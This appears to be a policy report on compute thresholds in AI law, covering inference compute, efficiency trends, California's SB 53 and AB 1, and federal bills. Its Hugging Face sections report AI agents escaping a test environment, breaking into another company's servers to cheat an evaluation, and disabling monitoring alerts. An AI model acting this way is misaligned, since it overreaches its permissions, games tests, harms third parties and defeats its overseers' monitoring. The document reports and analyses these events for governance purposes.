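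### Compute spent after training

Developers and users can also get more capability from a finished model by letting it work longer. Most tests of AI agents stop the model after a fixed number of tokens. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), varied that limit from small to very large on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

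For hacking, they estimated the longest task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, that an agent had at least an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For around 8% of the tasks in the institute's main hacking suite, agents succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

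Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The researchers think more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak. This is a security concern because hacking is one of the areas where an agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded.

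The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need for the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week's work billions. Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Over the past year, the trend in the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An agency that tests models with small token budgets would therefore underestimate both how capable they are and how fast they are improving.

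These amounts are small compared with the compute used in training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 50 million tokens take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so an operator could make 2.5 million such attempts before using 10^26 FLOP. A single dangerous task would therefore be too small to notice in any count of a company's computing.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's non-statutory code on frontier AI attach no duty to inference compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the developer compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra inference every time. Tools can also raise performance. In Epoch AI's comparison, o3 did much better when it could use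 tools, with no further training.

A regulator could try to govern inference through the cloud companies that run the models. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that fifteen of them rely on technology that large providers already use. But none would be adequate against a capable government running a model on its own machines, and people who fine-tune an open-weight model can remove the controls built into it. Cloud companies would also have to monitor huge numbers of short, automated requests, which raises more serious privacy questions than reporting a single training run does.

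### How fast a fixed line erodes

If developers need r times less compute each year to reach a given capability, the amount they need after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor, r, of about 6 each year. The paper uses a statistical model that puts the difficulty of tests and the ability of AI models on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test. At the estimated rate, a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP needs 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 10^25 after a little more than 15 months. By then, a new model could match the capability of one just above California's threshold while using too little compute to meet the EU's.

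Other published rates produce very different estimates. The last column below shows how much compute it would take in December 2026 to match what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved with the methods of October 2023, when Biden signed his order.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim international report, low end | 1.5× | 68 months | 2.8 × 10^25 |
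| Doubling every nine months | 2.5× | 30 months | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| CNAS, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 2.8× | 27 months | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Interim international report, high end | 3× | 25 months | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 15 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | 60× | 7 months | 3.1 × 10^20 |

The third row is based on an older CNAS projection that the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so the row excludes the effect of computation per dollar doubling every two years.

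The highest rate comes from the title of a LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. The rate cannot have held at this scale for three years, because it would have cut the compute needed to 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could do in less than two weeks. Readers of the post suggested that the rate might be too high because developers may tune newer models to do well on particular tests, the answers may have leaked into the training data, and reasoning models use more inference in place of some training. Those objections apply to some degree to any rate estimated from test scores.

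Even at the sixfold rate, three years of progress would let a developer today match a model trained with five times the compute of GPT-4, using little more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3. That may be true for mathematics or coding, especially if the developer can train on a stronger model's outputs, but it is harder to believe for general knowledge.

Comparing pairs of real models gives a rough check on how fast training efficiency improves. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of its estimated compute. If the two were equally capable, that would be a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, but V3 was better, so the true gain was larger. Kimi K2 Thinking came out less than 16 months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it with about a ninth of the compute, which implies a gain of more than fivefold a year. That pair overstates the trend, because Kimi K2 Thinking was unusually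 efficient and Llama 3.1 405B was not especially efficient for its time. A gain of between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year seems the most defensible estimate. At that rate, a model trained with compute right at a fixed threshold could be matched with a tenth of that compute 15 to 30 months later.

### Whether the thresholds are failing

Anthropic's disclosure concerns models that were themselves at the frontier, so it undermines what had been a good answer to such calculations. Defenders of thresholds had argued that efficiency lets followers match old capabilities with less compute, but that the leading developers would use the same improvements in even larger runs, so a high threshold would still catch new capabilities. Heim and Koessler relied on this argument when they proposed compute as a first filter.

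It also casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, which assumed that developers would keep dividing their compute among large and small models as before. If other companies have made the same choices as Anthropic, the true number could be much lower even though the supply of chips grew as expected.

A legislature could respond by lowering the threshold, as Anthropic proposes. At the sixfold annual rate, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would offset about 15 months of progress. Repeated cuts would soon cover developers that the thresholds were meant to exempt. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a university group could afford.

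Epoch AI doubts that updating the number would be enough. Its article argues that it would be if the only change were more efficient pretraining, but developers now combine pretraining with distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reinforcement learning, and researchers do not understand well how much each adds or how they interact. No single compute total could then represent capability, however often regulators revised it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation and release models with errors that more training would have corrected. Few companies would have much reason to do this if the reporting duty were as light as the one in Biden's order.

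### From the training run to the company

The same evidence can also be read as more favorable to compute as a policy lever. Models trained on less compute have mostly repeated what projects using more compute had already shown to be possible. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and DeepSeek's small distilled models depended on R1. Even V3 depended on experiments that its chip-hour count leaves out. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute.

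Leading developers use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. This fits the disclosure about Claude, since a company can keep its final runs small by using a lot of compute to find out how to make them efficient.

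A single training run may use very little of a company's computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, those chips could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use half a percent of that, or less than two days if every chip worked on it. A government that watched only for runs above that size could miss almost all of the company's computing.

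On this view, the right measure is a company's total compute. Outsiders can estimate that more accurately than the size of a training run. It would also become more informative if the leading companies used a much larger share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI thinks may happen within a few years.

Total compute is an imperfect guide to who has the best models. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek when DeepSeek's V3 overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A company with a large total may also use most of it to serve customers and very little for research, and only its internal records can show the split.

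Watching the largest companies also wouldn't contain a capability for long after one of them had found it. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer follow so closely. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN worries that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, or already can. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient, so another developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. If so, a secret project would need a large cluster for now, but at the rates in the table, the compute required could fall to a tenth of that within one to three years.

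## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. A bill introduced in December would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and widen the definition of a reportable incident. The wider definition would do much more than the lower compute threshold to make incidents like the one in July reportable.

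### SB 1047 and its cost condition

State Senator Scott Wiener made the first attempt in 2024 with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It had a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which was 3 × 10^25 operations according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators later added that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million.

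The cost condition reassured small companies, but it would have narrowed the law every year. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental prices, a developer in 2024 could do about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, that number would have risen to nearly 3 × 10^26 by late 2026. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold, and the California Legislature's bill text provided for yearly updates under a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million, which was set in the bill and would have risen with inflation.

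SB 1047 was much stricter than Biden's order. A developer would have needed a safety plan, the ability to shut its model down and a yearly independent audit, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, discussed in a later California Assembly analysis, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

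Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared four kinds of trigger: the size of the developer, the cost of making the model, what the model can do, and its effects once people use it. It found company size a poor guide by itself. Compute was the most attractive of the cost measures because a developer knows it early, but for most purposes the report recommended combining it with other criteria. Test results and observed effects seemed promising for safety rules but were harder to use. The report also urged legislators to include a way to update whatever threshold they chose.

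### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whatever the training cost. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much compute itself, so a company that makes small changes to somebody else's model does not become one.

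Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish basic information about each new frontier model. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

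The law was weaker than its earlier drafts, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. By contrast, the European Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

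Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but its models below that threshold do not count as frontier models. This exclusion has turned out to matter more than legislators could have known, because Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models are below the threshold. The legislature did foresee the general problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might require further legislation.

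Other states took a similar approach. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) notes that New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold. The act also covers distilled models and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since enacted a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

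### The incident

OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July 2026. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated and got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

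The fullest official account is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that it involved hundreds of AI agents acting together, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

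Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Why OpenAI had no duty to report it

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
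- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly a loss of control, but there are no reports of injuries and nothing suggests damage on that scale, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied. The evaluation was evidently not designed to provoke an attack on another company, so the exception for tests might not have protected OpenAI. But the state would have had to show both that the developer was deceived and that the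 risk of catastrophe was materially higher.

Accounts of the gap differ. Pho reported on 9 September that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which sets how serious an incident has to be and is separate from the compute threshold. Three months later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a web page introducing the bill to amend SB 53, called it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents had qualified. The vague wording of the fourth category could explain the doubt. Constantin puts more weight on OpenAI's models still being in testing. SB 53 attaches several duties to a model's release, but its definition of an incident does not require the model to have been released.

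None of these explanations involves the compute threshold. The models' training compute does not appear to be public, so some may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would have given OpenAI a second reason not to report. But on the state's reading, the incident did not meet the definition of a reportable incident, and it would not have done so even if every model involved had been far above the threshold. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not have required OpenAI to report it.

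Wiener told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that signing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits that description much better than SB 53's. Whether SB 1047 would have applied still depends on how much the experimental models cost to train.

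### Enforcement under other laws

Another part of SB 53 may have more force: large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so a promise in one of those documents becomes a legal duty. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company can breach this kind of duty without anyone being hurt, but it can also reduce its exposure by promising less.

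Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which have no compute threshold, rather than under SB 53. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

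The investigation also turned up information that SB 53's reporting system had not. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior is closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack is. The public may not learn whether OpenAI reported it, because *CA SB53* (California Legislature) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

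### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not an agent that switched off monitoring inside OpenAI.

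The request may also have served OpenAI's interests. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who pointed out that large companies can absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required a meaningful amount of compute. If so, a law requiring these safeguards of every company above a low compute threshold would seriously burden small developers.

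Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) took a more patient view in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published on 10 November. They describe SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

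The state's own recommendations came eight days later and went much further. The Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its proposals:

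- the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- it should also be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

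The summary calls for wider incident reporting and gives no new compute figure, which supports the view that the problem was the definition. Standards for all AI companies would also end the state's reliance on a single threshold, though the legislature could still vary the duties by size. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, so the recommendation to cover all companies is consistent with his veto. But the recommendations would also bring back much of what he vetoed by making outside checks and shutdown procedures mandatory.

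### AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the level the EU uses and Anthropic had been asking for since June. It also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

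The three California measures compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | AB 1 (introduced December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for the heaviest duties | None beyond the model threshold | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
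| Loss of control without injury | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Generally not reportable | Reportable, including incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |

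The biggest new element is embedded evaluators, who would work inside the largest developers. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

Mowshowitz lists Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as a co-author of the bill and Bonta as a co-sponsor. He strongly endorses it himself, provided legislators fix some technical problems. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, supported it based on what he had heard. Mowshowitz expects opponents to say that the bill favours the big laboratories, but he thinks it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to them. His claim is more plausible for the embedded evaluators than for the basic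 duties, which would apply to any developer above 10^25.

Work on the bill starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom will have left office before it could pass, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would decide whether to sign it. The same group includes SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that developers use for AI research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that some of the proposals could conflict with a federal draft that would override state laws on model development.

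### What a lower threshold would fix

Lowering the threshold deals with the fall in the compute needed to train a capable model. It would bring in those Claude models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, for example, and similar models from developers that have never trained anything larger. But further efficiency gains could offset much of the tenfold cut before it took effect. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 13 months after AB 1's introduction. If training efficiency improves between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability will have fallen by a factor of about 2.7 to 7 by then.

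Some strong models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, are already below the new threshold, so AB 1 would not cover them based on compute alone. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many developers whose models pose little risk.

Spending on research and development is a better basis for the heavier duties than either compute or revenue. It would cover a laboratory with rich investors and few customers, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out, and a company that keeps each training run small by spending heavily on experiments. A company could try to classify some spending as something else, so the state would need clear accounting rules. But AB 1 still requires a developer to have trained a model above the compute threshold, however much it spends on research.

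There is less reason to make incident reporting depend on training compute. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim and the state need to know about it whether training the model took 10^24 operations or 10^26. Reporting is also a small burden compared with hosting a team of evaluators. The main objection is the number of reports, because thousands of companies run AI agents that sometimes do things they shouldn't, and OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control. A duty to report only serious unauthorised access to someone else's systems, which is close to OpenAI's proposal, could reasonably apply to every developer. Less dramatic events, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, could remain reportable only for frontier developers, because such behaviour is most worrying in their models.

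Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, and companies already act on it. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. But a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A rule that applied only after a model failed an evaluation would have come too late. Regulators can use compute, or the developer's research budget, to identify which companies need a secure test environment and close monitoring before any testing begins.

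AB 1's assessment before internal use has a similar weakness if a developer can run tests without the same precautions. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation addresses this more directly, as does the state's recommendation of independent checks at every stage. Shorter deadlines would help only after someone had noticed the problem, because SB 53's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim.

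An evaluator inside the company might have noticed the earlier signs that Bonta describes, if OpenAI had given them access to the right logs. California would have to find people who can do this work without depending on the companies they inspect. Two laws Newsom signed in 2026 begin to address this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. State agencies are still implementing both.

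## Bills in Congress and the choice between compute, company size and capability

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress put forward four proposals for a federal law on frontier AI, and Anthropic circulated a fifth. None has passed. All five aim to regulate a few very powerful developers and leave small ones alone, but they identify those developers differently. Some use training compute, some also consider what a company spends or earns, and others rely more on tests of a model or an official's decision. The Trump administration has kept some models off the market, apparently without using a compute threshold.

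### What the proposals cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists separate definitions for frontier developers and large frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the line between them at $500 million in revenue, as in California's SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

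In July the two sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which combines compute with money. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
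- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must follow a published safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety practices continuously.

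The bill's definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack if the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare both proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. MONITOR would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but unlike the July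 version it would leave stronger state laws in place.

These accounts give more detail about what the newest bills would require than about whom they would cover. The announcement of the SAFE outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" but gives no number. In the table, "not given" means the summaries of a proposal include no figure.

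| Proposal or practice | Training compute | Spending or revenue | Capability or official decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Not given | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | Voluntary federal testing |
| Anthropic's framework, June, the basis of its leaked bill | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Capability threshold possible later |
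| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | Higher tiers need both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, or $5 billion and $10 billion, over 36 months | Commerce can suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft, November | Not given | Not given | Government safety standards; Commerce can block a release |
| MONITOR Act, December | Not given | Not given | Approval needed before release |
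| Federal practice since June | None known | None known | Classified tests of hacking ability; decisions about particular models |

### Anthropic's threshold and its draft bill

Under the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer would have to meet both the compute test and the size test. Anthropic based the compute figure on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It notes that this amount may fall over time, and that adding a capability threshold may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

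The size test protects start-ups. Anthropic's earlier policy statement, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's proposed revenue cutoff has since risen fivefold. With small companies exempt, Anthropic can argue for a lower compute threshold than the states use. Its December disclosure supports the lower threshold, because a federal law set at 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

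On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked it, mostly because it would give the government so little power over the companies it covered. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state frontier laws, so only Congress could make stronger rules. Hashim considered it better than the FRONTIER Act, however, on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

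The sharpest dispute was over blocking a model. To block one, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

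Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking a model because officials could abuse that power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not suit irreversible mistakes, and that the government needs to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

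### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft as too broad. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals.

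Sacks would be right about a law that used compute alone. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same run costs about $3.5 million now and will cost less than $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could pay. His objection applies better to the EU's law, which has a 10^25 threshold and no test of company size.

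This argument is much less convincing against Anthropic's framework. Cheaper training makes the compute test easier to meet, but not the size test. At today's estimated price, a start-up could do almost 300 training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year before the rental cost reached $1 billion. If the bill kept the framework's size test, as Cimino's description implies, such a company would be exempt until it had large AI revenues or was spending heavily on something else.

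The law would now cover roughly the companies most people have in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts about five frontier laboratories. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was nine times Anthropic's spending threshold. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify too. Amazon and Microsoft are large enough, and would be covered if they had trained a model of the required size. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so they would not have brought their developers under the law.

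More companies would qualify over time, mainly because AI revenue is growing. Anthropic's framework would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but a software company that adds AI to all its products could pass it quickly, depending on what counts as "AI-derived" revenue. The framework also does not specify whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model has developed it. If it has, many large software companies could be covered without doing a big training run. Congress could fix this by counting only the compute a company uses itself. Even without that fix, the law would cover large, established companies and leave out most of Silicon Valley.

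Sacks's figure also looks too high for frontier models in general. His hundredfold gap implies that leading models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are at less than ten times the threshold he objects to, and may not exceed it.

His own alternative is product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability does not need a size threshold, since anyone harmed can sue any developer. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and also subject them to government tests.

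### Comparing the triggers

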